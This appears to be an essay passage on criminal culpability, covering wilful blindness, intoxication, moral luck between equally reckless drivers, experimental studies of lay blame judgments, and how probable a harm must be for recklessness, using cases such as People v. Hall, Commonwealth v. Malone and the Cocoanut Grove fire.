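Some people are unaware of a fact because they deliberately avoid learning it. Simons describes a man who agrees to deliver a locked box to another city for $200. He has the key and knows that his client deals in marijuana, but he never looks inside. Drug offences typically require knowledge, and he may only strongly suspect that the box contains drugs. Many courts would convict him anyway, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, because he could easily have looked.

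The doctrine lets one state of mind stand in for another. Yaffe explains in *Intoxication, Recklessness and Negligence* that courts can justify this only if the state of mind the person had is at least as bad as the one the crime requires. To see how ignorance could be as bad as knowledge, imagine another arsonist who burns down a house for the insurance. She is reckless if she thinks there is a 5% chance that the fire will kill someone and refuses to wait an hour until the house is empty. Now suppose the house has a video feed that would show her that someone is very likely to die, and she switches it off because she doesn't want to know. Simons thinks this may justify punishing her as harshly as someone who knew. She could have learned with no trouble whether she was about to kill someone, and she stayed ignorant only to make it easier to go ahead.

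Not everyone who avoids learning something is this culpable. A courier may leave a box shut because the gang has threatened to kill him if he opens it, or because he has promised to respect a client's privacy. Another might have gone to the police if he had looked and found drugs. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch measures culpability by how much disregard for others' interests an act shows. He therefore treats wilful blindness as equal to knowledge only when the person's failure to find out was itself a serious wrong. The courier who wanted deniability meets this condition, as might a company that cancels a safety study for fear of the answer, but the courier under threat does not.

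### Blame for getting drunk

Courts also extend blame to people who are unaware of a danger because they are drunk. Yaffe imagines three passengers who each take someone else's suitcase at an airport. One realises that it may not be his and takes it anyway, so he is reckless. Another is in a hurry and doesn't check, so he is negligent. The third has had several drinks on the plane and sincerely believes the suitcase is his. Under section 2.08 of the Model Penal Code, courts treat the drunk passenger like the reckless one if he would have been aware of the risk when sober. They would not treat him this way if a flight attendant had secretly put vodka in his soda water.

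A natural explanation is that he is to blame for an earlier choice. Philosophers call this tracing, and even Alexander and Ferzan accept it for the man who decides not to write himself a note about his soft brakes. Similarly, someone who drinks five beers knowing he will drive home consciously takes a risk before he gets into the car.

But the Code's rule goes further than tracing can justify. It also covers someone who gets drunk at home with no plans to go out and does something dangerous that he could not have foreseen when he opened the bottle. Even the man who drank five beers may have foreseen only a small increase in the chance of an accident, much less than the danger he creates once he can barely focus on the road. Courts cannot solve the problem by saying that everyone knows drinking is risky. Simons points out that most drivers also know that phone calls and arguments with passengers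 are distracting. If such vague knowledge were enough, almost every careless driver would be reckless.

Yaffe raises another difficulty, which is that the law seems to count a drunk defendant's choice to get drunk against him twice. Courts usually compare him with a sober reasonable person when they decide whether he was negligent. They then treat his negligence as recklessness. Both steps rely on his choice to get drunk, so someone whose state of mind was no worse than any other drunk person's can end up guilty of a serious crime. Yaffe still defends the rule for people whose intoxicated negligence reveals values as bad as those of a reckless person. But he concedes that whether drunk people meet all his conditions depends partly on facts about intoxication that only further research can settle.

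After *R v G*, English courts kept a similar rule, asking whether a drunk defendant would have noticed the risk if sober. Caldwell himself would therefore probably have gained little from the decision that overturned his case. LawTeacher describes *Booth v CPS*, in which a court upheld the conviction of a drunk man who had caused a road collision and £517 of damage. The judges held that he must have closed his mind to the risk.

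Tracing can't justify blaming a driver who never considered having his brakes tested, because he made no earlier choice for which to blame him. Anyone who wants to blame him has to rely, as Hart did, on his capacity to take care, or show that he never thought about his brakes because he didn't much care whether he hit anyone.

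## Whether blame should follow awareness or the harm that results

Alexander and Ferzan would excuse the driver who never thought about his brakes. They would give the driver who knew her brakes were failing the same sentence whether or not she killed someone. Walen treats these conclusions as deeply connected, since both base blame only on the driver's choice. Hart and others reject the excuse for inattention. Some also think a death should affect the sentence, as it does in law.

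### Two drivers, one death

Suppose Carol and Diane each learn from a mechanic that their brakes are failing, and each drives home anyway to save a $40 taxi fare. Each has a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone. Carol gets home safely, but a man steps into the road in front of Diane, her brakes fail and he dies. Under the Model Penal Code, Carol faces up to a year in prison for reckless endangerment, and Diane up to ten years for manslaughter. Both women were equally reckless, so the grades of fault do not explain the difference. The possible outcomes and their probabilities were also the same for both when they set off, so outcome-based appraisal does not explain it either.

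Philosophers use the term "resultant luck" for luck in whether a risky act causes harm. Thomas Nagel made it a standard problem in *Moral Luck* (1979). One of his examples is a lorry driver who has not had his brakes checked recently and runs over a child. Another is someone who has left a baby in the bath with the water running and realises, while racing back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, but have merely been careless if it has not.

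Nagel thought that most of us hold two beliefs that cannot both be right: that people are to blame only for what they can control, and that someone who carelessly leaves a baby in the bath is more to blame if the baby drowns. He did not think that giving up the second belief would solve the problem. Luck also affects people's temperaments and the temptations they meet, so if we consistently ignored everything outside a person's control, we might find nothing left to blame them for.

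### The case for equal sentences

Alexander and Ferzan give up the second belief anyway. Simons, who largely agrees with them on this point, singles out two of their examples. In one, twenty people want to join a gang, and each must fire a rifle at the same victim. They know only one rifle holds a live round, but not which. It seems pointless to find out who fired it before deciding what each deserves. In the other, two children create the same risk of breaking a window, but only one breaks it.

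The window is the better example. Ordinary law might hold all twenty of the gang responsible for the killing because they helped one another, whichever rifle was loaded, so our reaction may have little to do with luck. The children are not accomplices, and many parents would still scold them equally. (They might make only one of them pay for the glass.)

Alexander and Ferzan also ask those who think bad luck increases blame why good luck does not reduce it. Suppose Diane's car had hit an armed robber and saved a cashier's life. Few people would think this made her decision to drive less reckless.

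Equal sentences could be harsh or lenient. If a hundred drivers did what Carol and Diane did, about one of them would kill somebody. If courts convicted all hundred and imposed the maximum each time, the sentences would total 109 years, with ten years for the driver who killed somebody and one year for each of the others. Dividing that total equally would give each driver about thirteen months. Diane's sentence would fall by almost nine years, while Carol's would hardly change. Giving everyone ten years instead would raise the total to 1,000 years, nearly all of it served by people who had hurt nobody.

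Walen also objects to Alexander and Ferzan's rule that nobody is culpable for a risk they can still control. He imagines a man who chases another through a crowd, waving a gun and looking for a clean shot, until he loses sight of him. The man might still have decided not to fire, so on their view he is culpable only for risks he had already created, such as frightening people. He is then only as culpable as a practical joker who runs through the same crowd with a realistic toy gun. If Walen is right that this is absurd, some of what makes the gunman culpable comes before any choice to fire. But his objection does not show that results matter, since the gunman caused no more harm than the joker.

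### The case for counting the death

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends the law's practice in *Placing Blame* (1997). He thinks a culpable choice is enough to deserve some punishment, and that causing the harm adds to what the person deserves. Without a culpable choice, causing harm deserves no punishment, so a careful driver who kills someone deserves none.

Moore relies partly on emotions as evidence about morality. Diane will probably feel far guiltier than Carol, and we would think badly of her if she didn't. But people also feel terrible about harm they caused without any fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this agent-regret. A careful lorry driver who kills a child will feel much worse than a passenger who saw it happen, though nobody thinks he deserves prison. Diane's extra anguish may also be agent-regret.

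Moore's other main argument is that the demand for control goes too far. If luck in results reduces desert, luck in circumstances and upbringing should too, since Carol and Diane did not control whether their mechanics warned them, or whether they grew up to be people who would risk a life for $40. Moore concludes that we should use "control" in its everyday sense, in which Diane did control whether she killed anyone, because she could have taken a taxi. Alexander and Ferzan reply that normal people control their choices whatever their circumstances and upbringing, but do not control what happens after they have created a risk. This difference between choices and results is real, but whether it is big enough to justify ignoring results depends on how free one thinks choices are.

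Walen agrees with Moore that luck is everywhere, and argues that people have to take primary responsibility for their own. If two people invest with equal care and only one makes money, the other cannot demand half the winnings. A couple who try and fail to conceive have no claim to help raise the baby of a couple who succeeded. Similarly, Walen thinks someone who culpably takes a risk must accept liability for whatever harm follows, provided the state has given notice. These comparisons show that unequal luck can be fair, but not that it affects desert, since nobody thinks the investor who lost money is more to blame than the one who made it.

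His other reasons are about what punishment does. He argues that it vindicates victims by showing that nobody can harm them without consequences. People who were carelessly endangered but not hurt usually want the offender to get no more than a telling-off. He also argues that people make far too many culpable choices for the state to police them all. Waiting for harm gives the authorities a manageable number of cases, and the threat of punishment still deters everyone else. These are good reasons for the state to spend its effort on Diane, but they do not obviously show that she deserves nine more years than Carol. Walen anticipates the complaint that he would punish people out of proportion to their culpability, and replies that Alexander and Ferzan's idea of culpability is too narrow.

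### Punishment as a lottery

The philosopher David Lewis suggested a way to treat the two women equally and still give them different sentences. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), he imagines courts that sentence offenders by drawing lots, with the odds set to match the risk each offender imposed. Carol and Diane would each have a 1-in-100 chance of the heavy sentence and would otherwise get the light one. Neither could complain of unequal treatment, because both faced the same odds.

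Lewis points out that the law already works much like this. When they set off, Diane and Carol each had a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone and facing ten years. The accident serves as the draw. It also sets the odds correctly without anyone having to calculate them, because a driver who doubles the danger to others doubles her own chance of the heavy sentence.

Many people would be appalled to see a judge draw straws in court. Given Lewis's comparison, they must either explain why it is better for chance on the road to decide the punishment or reconsider the current practice. He offered the comparison as a possible rationale for punishing successful attempts more heavily than failed ones, but did not claim that it removed every doubt.

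The lottery is less fair in real courts than in Lewis's imaginary ones. The police usually never hear about drivers like Carol, so most reckless drivers face either a ten-year sentence or no punishment at all. Treating punishment as a lottery also means giving up what Moore wanted to defend. On Lewis's account, Diane got the heavy sentence because she lost a fair draw, and she may deserve no more than Carol does.

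### Why tort waits for an injury

Carol does even better in a civil court, where she owes nothing because a person suing for negligence has to prove an injury as well as carelessness. The usual explanation is that damages repair a loss. Carol's driving caused no loss, but Diane's left a family without a father or his wages, and the family bears that loss unless Diane pays.

This makes resultant luck easier to accept in tort than in criminal law. A court that orders Diane to pay is choosing between her and people who did nothing wrong, so she is the obvious choice even if Carol was equally reckless. Walen compares criminal punishment to tort liability for this reason, but the comparison is imperfect because a prison sentence restores nothing the family lost.

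Economists have no objection to imposing liability only after an injury, as long as the people who cause injuries can pay for them. The prospect of damages gives a driver the same incentive as charging her in advance for the risk, and courts don't have to identify every dangerous trip and set a charge for it. But if a driver has only $50,000 and no insurance, a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone exposes her to an expected payment of at most $500, however high the damages.

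Making liability depend on injury can also be unfair to defendants. Jeremy Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995) considers drivers who are equally careless for a moment, only one of whom hits someone and owes a fortune in damages. Insurance makes this less unfair because drivers then pay mostly through premiums, whether or not they hit anyone.

The requirement of harm has exceptions. A person can sue over a deliberate, offensive touch that did no damage, and a court can sometimes order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. Some American states also let people exposed to a poison recover the cost of medical checks before they fall ill.

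### What people think about bad luck

Nagel and Moore both assume that most people blame the unlucky person more. Psychologists have tested this assumption, and their results depend on how they ask the question.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) gave people short stories that varied what a character wanted, what she believed would happen and what she caused. The harm she caused strongly affected how much blame and punishment people thought she deserved, but barely affected whether they thought she had acted wrongly. Cushman concluded that people judge wrongness mainly by state of mind, but also consider the harm when they judge blame and punishment.

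Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), suspected that this happened because most experimenters show each person only one ending. They wrote a story much like Nagel's, in which a mother leaves her two-year-old standing beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, believing that he will wait for her. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find that the boy has drowned. In the other the mother, Beth, finds him still standing where she left him. In one group, 196 Americans recruited online each read about only one mother. Another 95 read about both and rated each on the same scales.

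The first column of figures below shows how much harsher people were toward Anna when they read only one story. The differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Question about the mother | Extra harshness toward Anna, one story each | Share rating both mothers the same, both stories |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 0.44 | 89% |
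| How blameworthy was she? | 0.39 | 87% |
| How impermissible was it? | 0.26 (possibly chance) | 96% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 0.79 | 64% |

When people could compare the mothers, the great majority blamed them equally. Kneer and Machery repeated the experiment with a toymaker who buys paint from a firm with a history of lead contamination and doesn't test it. Three children die of lead poisoning in one version, and the paint is harmless in the other. Of the 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally, but only 55% would have punished them equally.

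Two results count against the worry that showing people both stories simply hints at the answer the experimenters want. The child's death was the only important difference between the stories, and putting them side by side made it impossible to miss. If people had thought the death mattered to blame, the comparison should have made its effect larger, but the effect shrank. People also gave similar answers to an abstract question about two people who do exactly the same thing with different luck.

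A further experiment, in which 566 people each read one story, tested why people judge Anna more harshly than Beth when they read about only one of them. People did not think Anna knew more about the danger than Beth did, but they thought an accident had been more likely. On average, they put the chance at 59% if the boy drowned and 47% if he didn't, though both figures seem far too high for five minutes beside a bath. They were therefore more inclined to say that Anna should have foreseen the accident. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was always likely to happen. In the toymaker story, it explained all of the effect that the experimenters could detect on judgments of wrongness and blame. The deaths still affected judgments of punishment after the experimenters had allowed for this bias.

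Nobes (2023) notes that most researchers in this area have concentrated on what a person intended and what happened. They have studied negligence much less, although resultant luck causes the most problems there.

These findings weaken Moore's appeal to emotion. If we resent Anna more because we have come to think the drowning was likely, our resentment rests on a mistake about the risk and is poor evidence that she deserves more blame. The findings also suggest that the conflict Nagel described is less common than he thought, at least in judgments of blame. A defender of Nagel could reply that people may give the same answer about both mothers and still find it much harder to be friends with Anna.

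Even after comparing the cases, more than a third of people in the bath study and nearly half in the toymaker study wanted unequal punishment. Some of them may agree with Walen that a child's death warrants a public response that a near miss does not. It is at least consistent to think that Carol and Diane are equally to blame but that the state should punish only Diane severely.

Jurors almost never make the comparison, because they see only one defendant, and usually someone is already dead or injured, as in the cases Viscusi gave his mock jurors. Kneer and Machery accept that everyday moral and legal judgment resembles their single-story experiments. Jurors who must decide whether a risk was substantial are therefore likely to overestimate it after a disaster. They may then find a defendant negligent when, on the same evidence, they would have cleared the defendant before the disaster.

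### Whether people care about awareness

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) found in *Sorting Guilty Minds* that lay people struggle to tell knowing from reckless conduct. They wrote 30 stories, each three sentences long, about a man called John who causes some harm, from spoiled junk mail to death. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly, and only the middle sentence changed. In one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he is aware of a substantial risk to cyclists but leaves the planks there because he wants to get on with his carpentry.

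The team recruited 1,326 American adults across all the experiments. Each person in the main experiments read one version of every story, and most rated, from 0 to 9, how much punishment or blame John deserved. People given no legal definitions punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm less and blameless harm least, as the Code does. But they punished knowing and reckless harm differently in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they punished recklessness more. Giving people the Code's definitions did not help them distinguish knowing harm from reckless harm.

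Shen and colleagues then asked 201 people to name John's state of mind with the definitions in front of them. They labelled only 40% of the reckless versions correctly, and called 42% of them knowing. The study therefore left unclear whether people saw no moral difference between knowledge and recklessness or could not tell them apart.

Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) tried to find out in *The Language of Mens Rea*, using clearer wording and another 1,613 people. They removed the phrase "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness because someone who acts knowingly also disregards a risk. The table compares the earlier results with those from the new definitions.

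| John's state of mind | Labelled correctly, 2011 | Labelled correctly, new definitions | Average punishment (0–9), new definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

Rewriting the stories as well helped further. People did better, for example, when John "realizes there is some risk" than when he realises that harm is "very likely". But even then they recognised recklessness only 59% of the time, and the gap between punishments for knowing and reckless harm did not grow. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people can see the difference under the right conditions but typically do not think it matters much morally.

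In the punishment column, people punished John 1.4 points more when he was aware of the risk than when he carelessly missed it, so they seem to think awareness makes him worse. But they also punished negligence 2 points more than blameless accidents, so most of them evidently do not share Alexander and Ferzan's view that negligence deserves no punishment. Their ratings fit better with Greenberg's view that awareness adds to blame but is not necessary for it.

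The small gap between knowing and reckless harm also does not clearly support Alexander and Ferzan, who treat knowledge as a kind of recklessness. On their view, someone who is practically certain of causing harm should be much more blameworthy than someone who sees a modest chance of it, if both have equally bad reasons. Participants in the experiments hardly distinguished the two. They may have thought that once John knew he was endangering others for no good reason, the exact odds did not matter much.

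Other experiments suggest that people are quick to condemn anyone who knew of a danger. Ginther and colleagues describe a study by Pam Mueller and others about an employer who sends a worker to do a dangerous repair. Thirty-five percent of people said the employer had harmed the worker intentionally, even when he thought the chance of injury was only 3%. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reports that Americans eligible for jury service can mostly apply the Code's grades with little or no training, but tend to think recklessness is enough for punishment where legislatures and courts require knowledge.

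In the early 1990s, Paul Robinson and John Darley found that people did punish knowing harm more than reckless harm. But they had shown each person every version of the same story, and Shen and colleagues think this made the differences too obvious. Comparing cases therefore seems to make people agree more with the law about states of mind and less about results. If careful comparison improves moral judgment, the Code is right to distinguish knowledge from recklessness and wrong to punish Diane so much more than Carol. That assumption is far from certain, because people who compare cases may also exaggerate whatever difference the experimenter has put in front of them.

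Culture may also affect the answers. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Justin Levinson in which Chinese students attributed more culpable states of mind to the same defendants than American students did, and were more willing to convict them of attempted murder.

None of these experiments closely resembles a trial. Participants were told what John was thinking, whereas jurors have to infer it from evidence and argue about it with eleven others. John also never had a good reason for what he did, so the experiments do not show how people weigh a serious risk against a real benefit. Still, the confusion between knowledge and recklessness could matter a great deal in court. According to Ginther and colleagues, someone who kills knowingly in Colorado must go to prison, for up to 48 years, while someone who kills recklessly may get only probation.

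### Looking for the line in the brain

If jurors cannot reliably tell knowledge from recklessness, the two might not be separate states of mind. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) looked for a difference by scanning the brains of 40 people while they played a smuggling game. On each turn, players saw one to five suitcases, exactly one of which held the valuable contents, and decided whether to carry a suitcase picked at random through a checkpoint. Players knew what they would be carrying if there was one suitcase, but knew only that they had a 1-in-5 chance of carrying the contents if there were five. The chance of a search varied from zero to 80%.

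The researchers trained a computer program to tell from the scans which situation a player was in. Among the 20 players who learned the risk of a search before they saw the suitcases, the program distinguished certainty from a 1-in-5 chance 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy depended strongly on what players knew when they saw the suitcases.

The result suggests that the Code's distinction corresponds to a real psychological difference. But the program compared certainty with a fairly low probability, and a court may have to distinguish certainty from a strong suspicion. It also used scans made during the decision, which no court will have. And a difference in brain activity is not necessarily a difference in culpability. The brain presumably also responds differently to a 20% and a 50% chance of harm, but taking either risk can be reckless under the Code.

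Opinion surveys have a similar limitation. If 87% of people had blamed Anna more than Beth, Alexander and Ferzan could have said that those people were wrong, and their argument about control would have been no weaker. Surveys count against a theory of desert only if it relies on what people think, as Nagel's puzzle and Moore's appeal to our emotions do. They matter more directly to legislators, who need rules that jurors can apply and that the public will consider fair.

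## How likely a catastrophe must be before taking the risk is reckless

Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person disregards a "substantial" risk, but the Code sets no minimum probability of harm. Any single number would be awkward, because a chance of death that seems too small to prosecute when imposed on one stranger may seem intolerable when imposed on a whole city, or on everyone alive.

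### A skier, a revolver and a nightclub

In April 1997, on the last day of the ski season, lift operator Nathan Hall finished his shift at Vail in Colorado and skied down toward the base of the mountain. An expert skier who saw Hall pass thought he was going straight down the slope at about three times the witness's own speed, with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, fracturing the thickest part of Cobb's skull and killing him.

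In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that courts must consider both how likely a harm is and how great it would be when deciding whether a risk is substantial. Two lower courts had refused to let Hall's reckless manslaughter charge go to trial, the second because it thought a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not". The Supreme Court rejected that rule. Someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger runs a substantial risk of killing, though the chance of death is at most one in six. But a high chance of some very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

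The justices considered justification separately from the likelihood of death, so even a surgeon whose operation is 75% likely to kill is not reckless if the patient will certainly die without it. Hall's only reason for skiing as he did was his own enjoyment.

A detective knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain in eleven years, and the justices accepted that the risk of Hall killing someone was "probably slight". But they thought courts should assess the risk of what the defendant actually did rather than the risk of the general activity. Driving a truck is not especially dangerous, for example, unless it is on a highway with failing brakes. Similarly, figures for all skiers are a poor guide to the danger from a trained racer who has lost control at high speed.

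The ruling decided only that Hall should stand trial. Jurors convicted him of criminally negligent homicide instead of manslaughter, as Judge Vogt notes in the later appeal decision, *People v. Hall*. He got 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. In Colorado the same risk is enough for either offence, so the jurors evidently thought the risk was substantial but were not sure that Hall was aware of it.

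Pennsylvania judges had put a figure on the danger in an earlier case. Malone, who was 17, suggested a game of "Russian poker" to a 13-year-old friend. They put one cartridge into a revolver with five chambers, according to Study Buddy Pro's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a summary for law students. Malone held the gun to his friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, and the third pull fired the fatal shot. In 1946 the judges upheld his conviction for second-degree murder and his sentence of five to ten years. Wiki Law School's *Commonwealth v. Malone* quotes their view that the consequences were "at least sixty percent certain", a figure based on three pulls on five chambers.

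Massachusetts judges considered a much less likely event. Barnett Welansky ran the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub. About a thousand people were inside one night in November 1942 when a bar boy lit a match to see a light bulb, and an artificial palm tree caught fire. Within moments the flames spread to the cloth ceiling and up the basement stairs. The emergency door at the top of those stairs had a bar that should have opened it when pushed, but someone had locked it with a key. An unlocked door would have let customers leave without paying. Firemen who broke the door down found a pile of bodies behind it.

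Welansky was convicted of manslaughter on nineteen counts and given concurrent sentences of twelve to fifteen years, although he had not caused the fire and had been in hospital for twelve days when it broke out. The judges explained in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944) that reckless conduct must involve "a high degree of likelihood" of substantial harm. Although a serious fire was very unlikely on any particular night, they considered how dangerous the club was "in the event of fire from any cause". With the exits locked or hidden, it was extremely dangerous. They also held that Welansky need not have recognised the danger himself, if an ordinary person in the same circumstances would have done so.

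### Two ways to read "substantial"

Under the Massachusetts test, a defendant was not reckless unless serious harm was highly likely, however terrible the harm and however bad the reason for risking it. Massachusetts judges still use similar language. Under *Instruction 6.240* (2011), written for trials of people accused of letting someone else assault a child, jurors decide whether bodily harm was "very likely". California has a comparable requirement for some reckless murders. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011), notes that Marjorie Knoller's guilt depended partly on whether keeping her dogs posed a "high probability of causing death".

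Alexander and Ferzan reject any minimum probability for recklessness. They weigh probability, harm and reasons together, so greater harm and worse reasons both lower the probability at which a risk becomes reckless. If B is the value of the reasons for taking the risk and L is the size of the harm, the risk is unjustifiable once its probability exceeds B ÷ L. If the benefit is worth $1 million and a death again counts as a $10 million loss, the limit is 1 in 10 when one person might die and 1 in 1,000 when a hundred might.

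The Colorado justices took a position between these two. In their view, greater potential harm lowers the probability that prosecutors must prove, but a worse reason for taking the risk does not, because the risk must be substantial before anyone considers the reason. The justices would therefore probably not call Frankie's careful drive to her intended victim's house reckless, although Alexander and Ferzan do.

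A minimum probability gives people fair warning and stops jurors from convicting over remote possibilities. Without one, even ordinary behaviour can look reckless. Suppose a woman with a cough flies abroad for a holiday that is worth $1,000 to her. The deaths of all 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion, so on the single scale she may fly only if the chance that she starts a pandemic that kills everyone is below 1 in 80 trillion. Nobody thinks she is reckless, even though the chance can't be shown to be that low. Alexander and Ferzan can excuse her if she never thought of the risk, but less easily if she is anxious and did think of it. A better reply is that at such odds staying at home might also lead to disaster, and nobody can tell which choice is safer.

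The main problem with requiring a minimum probability is that the figure depends on how a court describes the danger. In Malone's case, the gun had a 1-in-5 chance of firing on the first pull, 1 in 4 after one click, and 1 in 3 after two. A court that required death to be more likely than not could convict him only by counting the three pulls as one act, because no single pull met that standard.

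The nightclub gives an even wider range. Suppose the chance of a serious fire was 1 in 20,000 each night, and such a fire would kill someone nine times in ten with the exits locked. The chance of a death was about 1 in 22,000 on a single night, 11% over nine years of 300 nights each, and 90% once a fire had started. It makes sense to judge fire exits by the last figure, because they are useful only in a fire. But almost any harm becomes likely if a court assumes that most of the steps leading to it have already happened.

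### Three gambles with other people's lives

The two readings differ most over catastrophes. The table compares a revolver aimed at one person with two gambles that might kill all 8 billion people alive. The last column shows how much good each gamble would have to do to be justified on the single scale.

| Gamble | Expected deaths | Risk to each person exposed | Substantial if the floor is 1 in 8? | Substantial if the floor is 1 in 1,000? | Benefit needed |
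|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-6 chance of one death | 0.17 | 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | $1.7 million |
| 1-in-10 chance of 8 billion deaths | 800 million | 1 in 10 | No | Yes | $8,000 trillion |
| 1-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths | 8,000 | 1 in a million | No | No | $80 billion |

If recklessness required at least a 1-in-8 chance of harm, courts could convict someone who played Russian roulette with a stranger but not someone who took a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone, even if both did it for fun. That is hard to defend, since the second gamble has nearly five billion times as many expected deaths and puts each person in almost as much danger. A minimum of 1 in 1,000 would cover that gamble but still exclude a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which has 48,000 times as many expected deaths as Russian roulette.

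On the single scale, the 1-in-10 gamble is by far the worst of the three. No commercial purpose could justify it, because the benefit would have to be worth many times what the world economy produces in a year. It might be justified if it were the only way to stop a plague that had a 1-in-5 chance of killing everyone. Whether the 1-in-a-million gamble is justified depends much more on the reasons for taking it. A vaccine programme that carried this risk but was expected to save 100,000 lives would be justifiable, because the risk amounts to only 8,000 expected deaths. A company that took the same risk for $500 million in profit would be reckless if it knew the odds.

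Someone who compares burdens and risks one person at a time might let the company go ahead. Each person's 1-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of $10. If the $500 million went to 5,000 shareholders, each would gain $100,000, far more than anyone else could expect to lose. This method was already unattractive in the case of the gas cloud that might kill fifty residents of a large city, and it looks much worse when everyone might die.

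Expected deaths may also understate how bad the two larger gambles are. If everyone dies, there will be no future generations, so anyone who counts that loss should tolerate an even lower probability. The Colorado justices did not address harms of this size, but they set no minimum probability, and prosecutors could at least use their reasoning to argue that a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is substantial.

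### The builder who expects five deaths

Large projects create the opposite puzzle, because harm can be practically certain without anyone counting as a knowing killer. Suppose a builder employs 10,000 people on a long project and can predict from past accidents that about five will die, even with reasonable precautions. If fatal accidents are independent and each is unlikely, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no deaths is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The builder can therefore be about 99.3% sure that at least one worker will die, which seems to meet the Code's definition of knowledge, but no prosecutor would charge him with murder.

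Simons discusses a builder like this in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes knowing that an act will harm a particular person, or someone in a small group, from knowing only that a large activity will harm somebody. He thinks acting with the first kind of knowledge is ordinarily much more culpable because the risk is so concentrated. Each of the builder's workers has a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying, while the pilot of a cargo plane with a bomb on board is almost certain to die.

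The arithmetic supports Simons. If five builders shared the project equally, each would expect one death on his share and have a 63% chance of at least one. If fifty shared it, each would have about a 10% chance. None of them would be practically certain of a death on his share, although the workers would face the same danger and about five would still die. It would be strange if a single builder were a murderer only because he did all the work himself.

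Posner's rival explanation is that building is useful and blowing up planes is not. That clears the careful builder, but not one who could have prevented all five deaths with $100,000 of safety harnesses and decided not to buy them. Those deaths served no good purpose, so on Posner's view it is less clear why this builder should escape the highest grade of blame. Simons can say that he is reckless, and may be guilty of manslaughter for each death, but is not a knowing killer. Alexander and Ferzan would not need to decide whether he "knew", because they would compare five expected deaths with the price of the harnesses.

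Concentration does not explain every case. Suppose a drinks manufacturer learns that one bottle in a shipment of 100,000 contains a lethal poison, and sells them all because a recall would be expensive. Each buyer has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting the bottle, a much smaller risk than any of the builder's workers faces. Yet most people would probably say that the manufacturer knowingly killed whoever drank it. One difference is that the manufacturer knows a particular bottle is almost sure to kill somebody, whereas the builder knows only that some accidents will happen among thousands of ordinary tasks. If this is what matters, courts need to look at how the harm comes about as well as how widely the risk is spread.

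Suppose everyone alive takes a drug that kills one user in a million, each independently of the others. Its maker can be sure that thousands of people will die, with about 8,000 deaths expected. The 1-in-a-million gamble with everyone's life carries the same expected deaths and the same risk to each person, but whoever takes it can be 99.9999% sure that nobody will die. If being practically certain that someone will die counted as knowledge, the drug maker would get the higher grade of blame, although many people would fear the gamble more.

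### When people disagree about the odds

Most of the probabilities so far have come from counting a gun's chambers or past accidents. When a danger can't be measured in either way, a court must first decide whose estimate to use.

American courts usually say that they measure risk objectively, whereas Alexander and Ferzan would use the defendant's own estimate. Johnson sides with the courts, relying on a neglected phrase in the Model Penal Code, which tells jurors to judge the risk from the circumstances "known to" the defendant. Johnson would therefore work out the probability only from facts the defendant knew. This excludes facts the defendant had not learned, and also false beliefs, because no one can know something that is false.

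Malone claimed that he had loaded the cartridge so that the gun would not fire, according to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*. If he believed this, his own estimate of the danger was close to zero, and Alexander and Ferzan would have to judge him by it. Johnson's approach leaves the false belief out when assessing the risk. Malone knew that there was one cartridge in five chambers and that he would pull the trigger three times, so the risk was 60%. His mistake could still show that he was not aware of that risk.

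Few real dangers are as easy to calculate. Johnson mentions Sharan Williams, a Texas mother who left her two children with her boyfriend. His home had no utilities, and he often used candles for light. The children died in a fire. Jurors found Williams reckless, but the state's highest criminal court overturned the verdict and ordered an acquittal. To estimate the probability of a fatal fire, jurors need to know how often candles start fires, not just that the boyfriend used them. If Williams did not know how often this happens, it is unclear whether Johnson can let jurors use that information. If he can't, his approach may assign a lower risk to people who learn less about a danger.

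Sometimes experts disagree. Suppose one tells a company that its new microbe has a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone, and another puts the chance at 1 in a million. (Some AI executives have put the chance of a catastrophe from AI as high as 1 in 10.) A director who trusts both experts equally could average the two figures, which gives about 1 in 20, or 400 million expected deaths. If she thought the first expert had only a 1% chance of being right, the average would still be about 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths. Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher figure. With equal trust in both experts, that mean is about 1 in 3,200, or 2.5 million expected deaths.

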